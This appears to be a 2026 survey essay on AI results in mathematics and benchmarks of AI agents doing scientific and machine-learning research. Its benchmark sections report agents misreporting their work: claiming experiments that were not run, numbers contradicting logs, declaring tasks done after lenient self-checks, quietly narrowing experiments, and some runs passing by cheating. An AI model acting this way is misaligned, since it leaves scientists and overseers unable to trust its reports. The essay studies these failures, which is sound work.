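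On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of its Astra model, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. In the best known, Astra constructed a group that isn't sofic. Groups describe sets of symmetries, and a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can approximate it. Until then, every group that anyone had examined was sofic, but nobody could prove that all groups are. Another result concerns networks in which every two points are joined by a link in one of several colours. If the network is big enough, some triangle must have three links of one colour. With two colours the network needs six points, but mathematicians knew much less about how the required size grows with the number of colours.

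All ten proofs came with complete Lean certificates. OpenAI said that Astra produced the mathematical arguments and that its researchers turned them into papers. It put the cost of the ten solutions at roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. At GPT-6 Astra's higher prices, they would cost about $400 each. These figures exclude failed attempts, so they can't be compared directly with a budget that includes them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that some mathematicians objected to the release's lack of academic rigour.

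In the same month, an internal Claude model showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way to use complex numbers as coordinates on it. Mathematicians had wondered about this for about 80 years. The paper is about 120 pages long, and Yang-Hui He believes specialists accept it because Claude also translated the whole proof into Lean.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

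The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) estimates that the computing cost many millions of dollars, so the proof cost thousands of times as much as Astra's ten results together.

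In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved, with heavy use of AI, that a flow can break down with no outside force. This is a stronger result because the breakdown comes from the fluid's own motion, not from a force designed to cause it. A post by Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026), links to a version of the proof that a computer can check.

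Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, whose employer competes with OpenAI. Klainerman, a mathematician who sympathises with Buckmaster, relays part of his account. Buckmaster reports that when he said he would make the circumstances public if OpenAI released its result as planned, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as an implicit threat.

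OpenAI denies having seen the unpublished work, according to Live Science. Buckmaster had been using the company's coding tool, and OpenAI says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people can hear which approach a colleague is taking without seeing any of his work. To settle the matter, outsiders would need a dated record of what OpenAI's staff knew and what instructions they gave the agents. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is evidence that the agents could carry out a strategy people gave them, which was still very difficult. If OpenAI is right, the agents may have found the strategy as well. Buckmaster credits the ideas behind his programme to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

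### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It also disclosed roughly how many problems it had given the model, which companies rarely do. The number was about 4,000, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. They report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% have a complete Lean certificate.

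| | Number of problems | Share of the 4,000 posed |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution | about 234 | about 6% |
| Complete Lean certificate | about 156 | about 4% |

Any of these percentages could reasonably appear in a headline as the model's success rate. The 6% figure best fits the ordinary meaning of "solved", provided the proofs without certificates are correct. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and 17 cases out of 372 is not many. But nobody can read 722 papers carefully in four days, so readers were likely to find more errors. Yang-Hui He later wrote that mathematicians generally agree the release contains both work worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and claims that are wrong.

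As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that all the Lean statements in the release match the original problems. An error in one result can also invalidate other proofs that rely on it. For example, one paper addresses whether an algorithm could tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release.

The most remarkable paper is about the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the line down the middle, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only near the strip's edges, in thin regions that get thinner further up. The model proved that the strip has no zeros to the right of 7/8 and,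 by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8.

This limits the difference between the count of primes below $x$ and the predicted value to roughly $x^{7/8}$, which is about $10^{14}$ for $x=10^{16}$. The Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to about $10^8$, a million times smaller. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" and said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the hypothesis. The new theorem has a Lean certificate, and its formal statement is nine lines long, so it is easy to compare with the original.

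### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page announcement that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, together with a Lean proof of 17 million lines. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes the general method. The agents propose a strategy, break it into smaller claims and try to prove each one, while some of them supervise others and abandon dead ends. The mathematician frames the question and steers the agents. Alpöge describes repeated attempts of this kind. The proof was therefore less autonomous than the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, although it settled a far more important problem.

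No human has read the proof, and Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can still trust it because Lean has checked it, and they had written the statement of the hypothesis in Lean long before anyone could prove it. In August, three months before the proof, Tao had warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain.

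### What the announcements leave out

Tao gives this warning in the same essay as his template, where he also complains that most of the evidence comes from announcements rather than controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaints into four shortcomings and add a fifth. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Outsiders can't tell how much people guided the model, or how much of the solution was already in the literature. And nobody gives different models the same problems under the same conditions, so it is unclear which model could do what, and when.

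The shortcomings affect the unit distance result and the October release differently.

| Shortcoming | Unit distance | October release |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported failures | OpenAI tried "a collection of Erdős problems" and did not give its size | OpenAI disclosed that it posed about 4,000 problems |
| Hidden costs | no price, but a chart of success rates at different budgets | an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
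| Human guidance | the model found the argument in one attempt | OpenAI published prompts for only ten results |
| Contamination | no earlier solution, though most ingredients were in the literature | differs from paper to paper, and specialists have to judge each one |
| No comparison of models | one informal test of another model | one unreleased model |

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's chart for the unit distance problem shows that the model solved it in about half of its attempts at the largest budget, so the solution was probably not a lucky accident. But this rate doesn't show what share of open problems the model can solve, because OpenAI measured it only after it knew that the model could solve this one. A model could succeed in half of its attempts at one famous conjecture and still fail every time on a hundred others.

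For October, we know the number of attempts, 4,000, but not their total cost. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of three hours per published result, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of each at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions. The cost could be higher, since a model may work longest on the problems it can't solve. OpenAI also says that the zeta function paper did not come from its standard procedure, so the average is probably a poor guide to what that theorem cost.

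The informal comparison in the table comes from the mathematician Xiao Ma. Soon after the unit distance announcement, he found that GPT-5.5, which was publicly available, also disproved the conjecture when he gave it a small hint. So a single sentence from a person who knows where to look may be enough for a model to solve a famous problem it otherwise couldn't. Without seeing the prompts, readers can't rule out such a hint in most of the October results.

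FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these doubts, but its scores come from far fewer problems.

### Are the models only recombining known techniques?

Klainerman accepts that many of the new proofs are correct but thinks people overrate them. In his view, established fields of mathematics suit AI unusually well because people have already stated the questions, developed the concepts and published the methods. A model can search that literature, combine techniques and test one route after another, but it hasn't created new concepts or fields. He gives the example of the equation of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula with roots can solve it, and mathematicians have essentially forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois explained why in terms of symmetry, and his explanation transformed algebra. Klainerman compares solving a famous problem to what Abel did, and thinks work like Galois's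 matters more.

Many AI solutions to obscure Erdős problems clearly just recombine known methods, a criticism Bloom has made himself. But he and Adamczewski distinguish three problems from the rest: the unit distance conjecture and two from Astra's August release, including the one about coloured networks. Mathematicians had written numerous papers on all three and proved partial results. If a routine combination of known methods were enough, one of those mathematicians would probably have found it.

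Bloom explains more specifically why mathematicians missed the unit distance construction. He says one person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős always said was true, believe that larger number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers to complete the construction. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a long time and often fail. He told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that AI systems can work in such difficult areas for longer than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

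Understanding AI concludes that the model introduced no new technique and benefited from wide knowledge and patience. That seems right as an account of how the model succeeded, but specialists disagree about whether it diminishes the result. The number theorist Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to one of the best mathematics journals without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample after trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

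Gowers tries to turn this intuition into a measurement. He considers the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take up $k$ bits, there are $2^k$ possible series, and the expert could in principle try every one. Gowers therefore suggests a difficulty of something like $2^k+t$, where $t$ is the time the expert needs once they have the right hints. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, and thirty bits mean over a billion. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. There are only two options, but this hint is worth more than one bit because almost everyone expected a proof. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, would be to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short, and that the 2011 proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a related Erdős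 conjecture would need a much longer one. He admits he is speculating, and nobody has computed such a number for a real proof.

The idea is still helpful because it replaces the choice between "recombination" and "real originality" with a scale. Proofs differ in how hard it was to find the right combination, and AI has clearly moved up that scale since the obscure problems of January.

Results since May are evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly stumbles on counterexamples. Only 78 of the 372 October results (21%) are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove general statements. The Riemann hypothesis is a general statement that nearly everyone believed, so Alpöge and Claude had to find a proof of the kind that Gowers had said would disturb him. The zeta function paper is a more mixed case because it contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its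 contribution as making two existing methods work together.

None of these results refutes Klainerman's point about new concepts. Yang-Hui He helped devise the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must produce, without human help, a conjecture that is precise enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He knows of no major conjecture that passes. The largest proof isn't yet evidence for or against Klainerman's point, because nobody has read its 17 million lines of code. Pagel thinks it almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, and perhaps new techniques.

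## Can agents carry out an empirical research project?

No tool can check an empirical result the way Lean checks a proof. A paper's calculations can be correct and its conclusion still wrong, as in the hip-surgery study if frail patients explain the longer stays. A paper can also describe an experiment that nobody ran, and someone who reads only the paper may never find out. If the question is open, there is also no reference answer to compare with the result.

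Benchmark designers have found several ways to grade empirical research projects. Some withhold a published paper from an agent and check how close the agent gets to the paper's results. Others ask scientists to turn one of their own finished projects into a task. The most ambitious start from an unanswered question and have a scientist specify in advance what a successful paper must contain.

### Fifteen follow-up papers

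For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, on subjects from quantum computing to colour vision. Some require a better method. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. In these, the agent must first decide which experiment would answer the question.

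The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and a long specification that includes every condition the graders will apply. It can search the internet and has no time limit. When it stops, software restarts it in the same workspace and asks it to assess the state of its work, for up to five rounds or until it judges the work complete. It hands in a paper, the code and the logs, which must meet three conditions:

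- Integrity: the claims and numbers in the paper match the code and the logs.
- Completeness: the paper and all the required files and records are there.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the standard that the scientist set for this follow-up.

Each condition has many separate items, and under the main rule a paper must pass every one. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, taking over 14 hours per paper on average. None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The judge found that 90 of them had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the logs, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.

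Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, in which a paper passes a condition if it meets at least 90% of the items. The table shows how many of the 15 papers passed.

| Agent's model | Integrity, every item | Integrity, 90% of items | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
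| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed every item for completeness, and none did so for sufficiency. Based on the counts, at most 8 of the 135 papers could have met all three conditions even under the looser rule: four by GPT-6 Astra, three by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

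### One task and one failed paper

One of the original papers is about instruments that measure a material point by point with X-rays. Every measurement takes time, so software chooses where to measure next. It uses kriging, a statistical method that estimates the values between the measured points and how uncertain each estimate is. In the follow-up, the agent has to find a better rule for choosing the next point. The agent tests its rule on five artificial functions whose true values it knows, and compares the rule with two existing ones, SMART and gSMART.

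An early draft of the task called for improvement on the "vast majority" of the functions. The final version reserves the highest rating for a substantial speed-up on at least four of the five. Suppose that after 200 measurements, SMART reaches an error of 5% and gSMART reaches 4%. The new rule must then reach 4% within 100 measurements. It must also beat both older rules by a clear statistical margin for most of the budgets tested. An item passes only if it gets the highest rating, so a modest speed-up fails.

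Claude Opus 4.8 devised a rule, ran the comparisons and wrote a 14-page paper. On one function, a three-dimensional diffusion problem, the agent's analysis script printed "REGRESSION". The agent noted that gSMART was stronger on this function and called the result "an honest non-win". It later acknowledged that it had missed the required twofold speed-up. Although it had no deadline and could have tried another rule, it finished by describing the overall result as "a real but modest advance rather than an inflated one".

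The agent reported this disappointing result candidly. But it also stated that it had run each of five methods ten times on each function, when it had run one method, measuring on a regular grid, only once. A grid involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have given the same numbers, and few human referees would object to leaving them out. The statement was still false, and the specification had called for the repeats. Lee and colleagues stress that such gaps are not evidence that the agent made up the runs it reported. All 15 of Opus 4.8's papers failed on integrity, and this one also fell short of the scientist's standard.

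Claude Fable 5 made a more serious mistake on the same task. Its paper gave one setting of the new rule as 1 throughout, but the model had launched runs with that setting at 0.5. A reader who tried to repeat the work from the paper would test a different rule.

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had to run four test configurations on the quantum noise task before starting the main study. While the first was still running and the other three had not started, it wrote in its notes that all four "were run" and checked against published data. When the first run finished, it gave an angle of about 0.21π, but the correct value was −π.

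### How much does "none of 135" mean?

The result of zero is less dramatic than it sounds, because a paper has to pass every item. GPT-6 Astra passed about 84% of the items that concern completeness and sufficiency. If a paper had 20 such items and passed each independently with that probability, it would pass all 20 only about 3% of the time. Real items are not independent, but a good paper can clearly fail this test. Nobody has written the 15 follow-ups by hand, so we don't know how often a scientist's own paper would pass.

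Some of the items also look more like paperwork than science. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from a few sentences by each scientist, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Several edits corrected the science or relaxed demands that were too strict. But 128 of the 135 papers still failed because they lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the main experiments. The plan matters because it shows that the agent didn't choose its test after seeing the results. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets.

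The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine models and came first. Lee and colleagues checked its grading by sending each scientist three anonymous papers by other models and comparing the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with all of them. The rubrics also covered 94% of the 133 weaknesses that scientists raised as if reviewing for a journal, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. Both figures were lower for scientific quality, where the rubrics covered 75% of 73 criticisms and the judge agreed with 64% of those. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which is hard to turn into a checklist item.

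This is good evidence that the judge detects the faults a scientist would notice. It doesn't measure false alarms, because the comparison started from the scientists' criticisms rather than the judge's. The scientists also weren't asked to compare the papers with the code and logs, so the check provides little evidence about the 114 integrity failures.

The second check was to grade 52 papers four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, an alternative judge, did so for 57.7%. Claude's four verdicts on whether a paper met all three conditions agreed for 51 of the 52 papers (98.1%), so at least one verdict on the remaining paper must have been a pass. The finding that no paper met all three conditions is therefore partly a result of choosing GPT-6 Astra, the stricter and steadier judge, although a pass that the same judge didn't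 give consistently is hardly a success.

I trust the broad result, that these agents rarely or never produce a follow-up the scientist would accept, much more than the exact counts. The integrity ranking is less certain because it depends on a single judge, which also graded its own papers.

### Projects that somebody has already finished

Grading is firmer when a task comes from a scientist who has already done the project and knows which numbers are right. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on the physicist's own research. The physicists report that the original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent gets a brief like one a supervisor might give a new student, with a goal and some questions to look into but no method. It has ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper.

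A program checks the numbers against reference values. A second agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then grades the paper and the record of the work against the physicist's rubric. Some rubric items are blockers, which the work must satisfy to be scientifically valid, and others only affect the quality score. To pass, a run must get the numbers right and satisfy every blocker. Each model tried every task three times.

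| Model | Numbers right | Full pass | Tasks passed at least once in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.8% | 27.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.3% | 23.2% | 30.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.0% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

The best model passed on about a quarter of its runs, so agents can sometimes complete a whole project of this kind. This is far better than zero, though the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly. The physicists had already shown that their projects worked, whereas a follow-up in *Into the Unknown* might not have succeeded for anyone.

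Grading only on whether the numbers were correct would make the agents look much better. About 40% of Opus 5.5's runs with correct numbers failed a blocker, as did nearly three quarters of Gemini 4 Argon's.

In one task, the agent must find the frequency at which a laser switches a row of strontium atoms from a disordered state to an ordered one. The switch is sharp only in a long row, but the simulated apparatus holds at most three atoms. So the agent has to measure the properties of a few atoms, build a model from them, simulate longer rows and extrapolate. It also has to find out from the literature how the ends of the row affect the result.

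GPT-6 Astra failed this task all three times. It took more measurements than would be practical in a real laboratory, did not calibrate the device and made a conceptual error in extrapolating from a row with open ends. It treated the simulator as a source of unlimited data, although the brief presented it as a piece of equipment.

The physicists read all 168 runs that GPT-6 Astra made at a slightly lower effort setting and labelled what had gone wrong, often with several labels per run. The model lacked rigorous thinking in 48% of the failed runs, lacked an expert's intuition in 34%, had problems with the literature in 27% and did not follow the instructions properly in 26%. Coding errors and gaps in physics knowledge were less common. The physicists also found nine runs that the graders had wrongly failed because of a flawed task or a mistake by the reviewing agent, errors that only experts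 reading the runs could find. Correcting them raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%.

You and colleagues also tested whether a model favours its own family when grading, by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade some of the runs. It passed 44 of 166 runs by Opus 5.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 37. On GPT-6 Astra's runs, the two graders' totals were 26 and 25. Claude was therefore more lenient than Sol towards Claude's runs, but Sol showed no sign of favouring GPT-6 Astra, its OpenAI relative. This is mildly reassuring about the grading in *Into the Unknown*, though GPT-6 Astra may not grade as Sol does.

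The physicists' own papers scored 96.2% on average under the relevant parts of the rubrics, so physicists can meet those requirements, although a physicist naturally writes a rubric that suits their own paper.

Agents do better when a scientist has already laid out the work. GPT-6 Astra scored well above half on Terminal-Bench Science, whose tasks are computational workflows that the contributing scientists have run themselves, with tests to check the result. AstaBench collects problems from across the research process and also grades them against answers or criteria fixed in advance. An agent that succeeds on such tasks can be useful to a scientist who knows what to ask for.

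### Matching a hidden paper

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has 40 tasks in ten fields. Experts build each task from a published paper. They hide the paper and give the agent the research question, the raw data and some related papers. A rubric based on the hidden paper gives 50 points to work as good as the original and more to work that goes beyond it.

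In one task, the agent gets thousands of estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes. If a certain kind of very light particle existed, it would slow the spin of black holes within a certain mass range. A black hole that still spins fast is therefore evidence against some versions of the particle. The agent must work out which particle masses the data exclude and then how strongly the particles could interact with one another.

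The best agent, Claude Code, averaged 21.5 points. The average of the best language model score on each task was still only 26.5. Agents most often lost points by running a different experiment from the one in the paper, offering evidence that didn't match, or missing the central scientific idea. The strongest model in the simple shared harness was Claude Opus 4.7, so these scores probably understate what models of late 2026 can do.

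The design also has a problem. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) argues that a rubric built around a hidden paper measures recovery of the paper's findings rather than discovery, since it can't easily credit a well-supported claim missing from the paper. The rubric's points above 50 are meant to deal with this. But "ran a different experiment" is a fault only if the paper's experiment was better, which is hard to judge with a rubric that started from the paper.

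*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* therefore sets no target. Its agents get data and a neutral goal, and a model grades the evidence for whatever findings they claim. Four harnesses running the same model all scored between 58 and 60 out of 100. The agents got about 35 of 45 points for evidence that others can trace and check, and 8 or 9 of 10 for novelty. But they got only about 2 of 15 for control tests, 1 or 2 of 15 for showing that the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis, and almost none of the 10 for confirming it on other data.

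A control test checks whether the same result would appear if the supposed cause were absent. In the hip-surgery study, one control would be to compare equally frail patients on Fridays and Tuesdays. GPT-6 Astra left out such a test in a *FrontierPhysics* task that involved measuring a preferred distance between galaxies, left over from sound waves in the early universe. In all three runs, its analysis returned a precise distance even when the input data had no such feature, so the result couldn't show whether the feature was there. The rest of its cosmology was correct.

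### Predicting without explaining

Scientists usually want to explain why something happens as well as predict what will happen next. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two abilities separately in *EurekaBench*. Each of its 26 problems, drawn from six fields, starts with a puzzling observation. The agent runs experiments in a simulator or on computer models, then submits a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

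The grading has three parts. Two model judges check that the explanation doesn't violate basic assumptions of the field. A test on new data measures how accurate the predictions are. The judges then answer yes-or-no questions, 306 in total, about what the explanation allows a scientist to understand. For a problem about an Antarctic ice shelf, the questions include whether the explanation shows why ice deforms differently when compressed than when stretched. A formula could predict the movement of the ice quite well without explaining this difference.

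| | Predictions | Insight questions | Problems with a basic violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Scientists' existing work | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two models predicted equally well, and almost as well as the scientists' own solutions, but Fable 5.1 supported many more of the insights. Good predictions evidently don't guarantee understanding. Geng and colleagues say the agents treated discovery as optimising a score, even though they were told in the instructions that another scientist would evaluate their insights.

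The comparison with people is not quite fair to the agents, which had four hours and one graphics processor for each problem, while the human entry is everything that scientists have worked out about it so far. Some of the insight questions also come from those scientists' own findings. The gap between 42% and 70% therefore probably overstates the difference in ability. The basic violations are harder to excuse, because an explanation that contradicts the accepted foundations of a field usually needs very good evidence. The agents made such violations on at least ten of the 26 problems.

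### Unable, careless or dishonest?

A wrong statement in a paper can come from inability, carelessness or a willingness to say that the work is done when it isn't. The remedies differ, so it matters which one we are looking at. Lee and colleagues made a start by reading the records of 64 papers from seven of the nine agents, leaving out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They looked for three habits that they had chosen beforehand:

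- Lenient self-checking, in 58 of the 64: the agent accepts a limited check as proof that the whole task is done.
- Failure to backtrack, in 34: the agent recognises that it has missed a requirement, and writes this down instead of trying something else.
- Narrowing the task, in 21: the agent runs fewer or easier experiments than the specification asked for, without permission.

Claude drafted the labels and three of the researchers checked them. They initially disagreed about 36 of the 192 labels, so the counts are approximate. All but six of the audited papers showed lenient self-checking, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those six.

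Some of this is plain error. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a quantum algorithm at two sizes, but left the smaller size out of the list of runs. It then wrote a checking program that used the same list, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent believed it had finished, although four planned runs had never started. A person can easily make this mistake, and checking the runs against the original plan would catch it.

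In other cases the agent could have found the fault but didn't look for it. Claude Opus 4.8 declared one paper "verified end to end" after concluding that a table of the method's inputs was complete. Hundreds of steps later, it noticed that the table listed only 17 of the 27 inputs. In between, it had searched for compilation errors and leftover placeholder text, which doesn't test the science. When it read the paper from start to finish, it found nine substantive errors, so the weakness was in deciding what to check. Training seems a likely cause, if it rewards a tidy finished document more reliably than a sound one, but the record isn't enough to confirm that.

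Agents that were too easily satisfied also lost their remaining rounds of help, because the software restarted an agent only while the agent considered its work incomplete.

Narrowing an experiment is harder to judge. GLM-5.3 cut the number of image filters from 64 to 16 after estimating that a set of image-processing runs would take 30 hours, though no deadline required the cut. Claude Fable 5 also shrank an experiment on the same task, but because the machine had about half the memory the agent had planned for. A student would ask a supervisor about such a change, but an agent working alone has nobody to ask. Lee and colleagues accept that these changes can be reasonable in research. An agent that makes one should at least report it prominently.

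An agent's failure to backtrack may well reflect a limit of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for a better way to model the forces between atoms, made substantial attempts to improve its method, according to the audit. The method still did worse than the older one on three new materials, and the agent reported this. It may have given up too soon or had no better idea. The polymer task in *FrontierPhysics* is a clearer case. In all three runs, GPT-6 Astra adjusted other parameters instead of correcting a wrong sign in its model, which suggests that it couldn't locate the problem. But a lack of physics knowledge doesn't explain why it then claimed to have validated the model while an appendix described the unresolved problem.

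False claims of finished work seem most likely to reflect a model's honesty or training, because their frequency varies so much between models on the same tasks. The judge in *Into the Unknown* flagged them in 11 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers but only 2 of Claude Opus 5.5's, and in 12 of Kimi K3's but only 1 of GPT-6 Astra's. Ability can't fully explain these differences, even if more able models finish more of the work and so have less to lie about. By the strict rule, none of Opus 5.5's papers and only one of GPT-6 Astra's were complete, so both models nearly always had something missing and rarely claimed otherwise.

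These counts come from GPT-6 Astra's own grading, but the physicists' reading of its runs supports the same conclusion. They labelled only two of the 168 runs as containing fabricated evidence, data or literature, and recorded no case of an agent hunting for the answers or tampering with the tests. They were mainly looking for why runs had failed, so they may have overlooked smaller false statements. Even so, the newest models seem to have improved more at reporting their work truthfully than at doing work a scientist would accept.

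Before calling a false claim dishonest, we would want to know that the agent had the correct information. GLM-5.3 did, since it had just noted that three of its four configurations had yet to run. But it may have drafted the text for when those runs finished, as people also do, and then not returned to it. Its written steps are not reliable enough to show whether this is what happened.

A simple test would distinguish between some of these explanations. After an agent declares its work complete, a person could name one requirement it had missed and let it continue. If it then met the requirement, it had been able to do the work but had failed to check for it. If it tried several approaches and all of them failed, it lacked the ability. If it replied that it had already run the experiment, the person could check the logs to see whether that was true.

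## Can models do machine-learning research?

Machine-learning research produces the methods that companies use to build language models. A model that did this research well could speed up the building of its successor, which might then speed up the next one, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Because of this possibility, people watch the field closely, and AI companies include thresholds for it in their safety frameworks, the published rules on when a more capable model needs stronger precautions. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's threshold is met when its models' overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

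Machine-learning research also suits agents unusually well. Its experiments are programs, so an agent needs no laboratory, and a computer can often score the results.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress here comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading models. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation arrives at the number:

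1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent tries each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by cheating and rescore them.
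3. Software fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds at eight of ten 1-hour tasks, five of ten 4-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. With $\beta=1$ the formula simplifies to $h/(h+t)$, and $h=4$ hours fits these results exactly, because 4/5 is 80%, 4/8 is 50% and 4/20 is 20%. The agent's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

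Real curves are flatter than this. In May 2026, METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. This eightfold gap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 2/3. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person under a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, but the calculation shows that a 12-hour horizon is weak evidence that a model will complete any particular piece of work.

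The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't treat a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because it only counts work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

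### When models outrun the tasks

The May estimate of 12 hours had an error range of 5 to 61 hours. The range was so wide because the model was close to the limit of the test. The software estimates the 50% point from a mixture of successes and failures, so when an agent passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to locate that point. A horizon of 50 hours would then produce much the same results as one of 12 hours.

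The long tasks were also the least certain part of the data. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate. Small choices in the analysis also mattered more at this length. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons far more than older models' horizons, and the correction lowered some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

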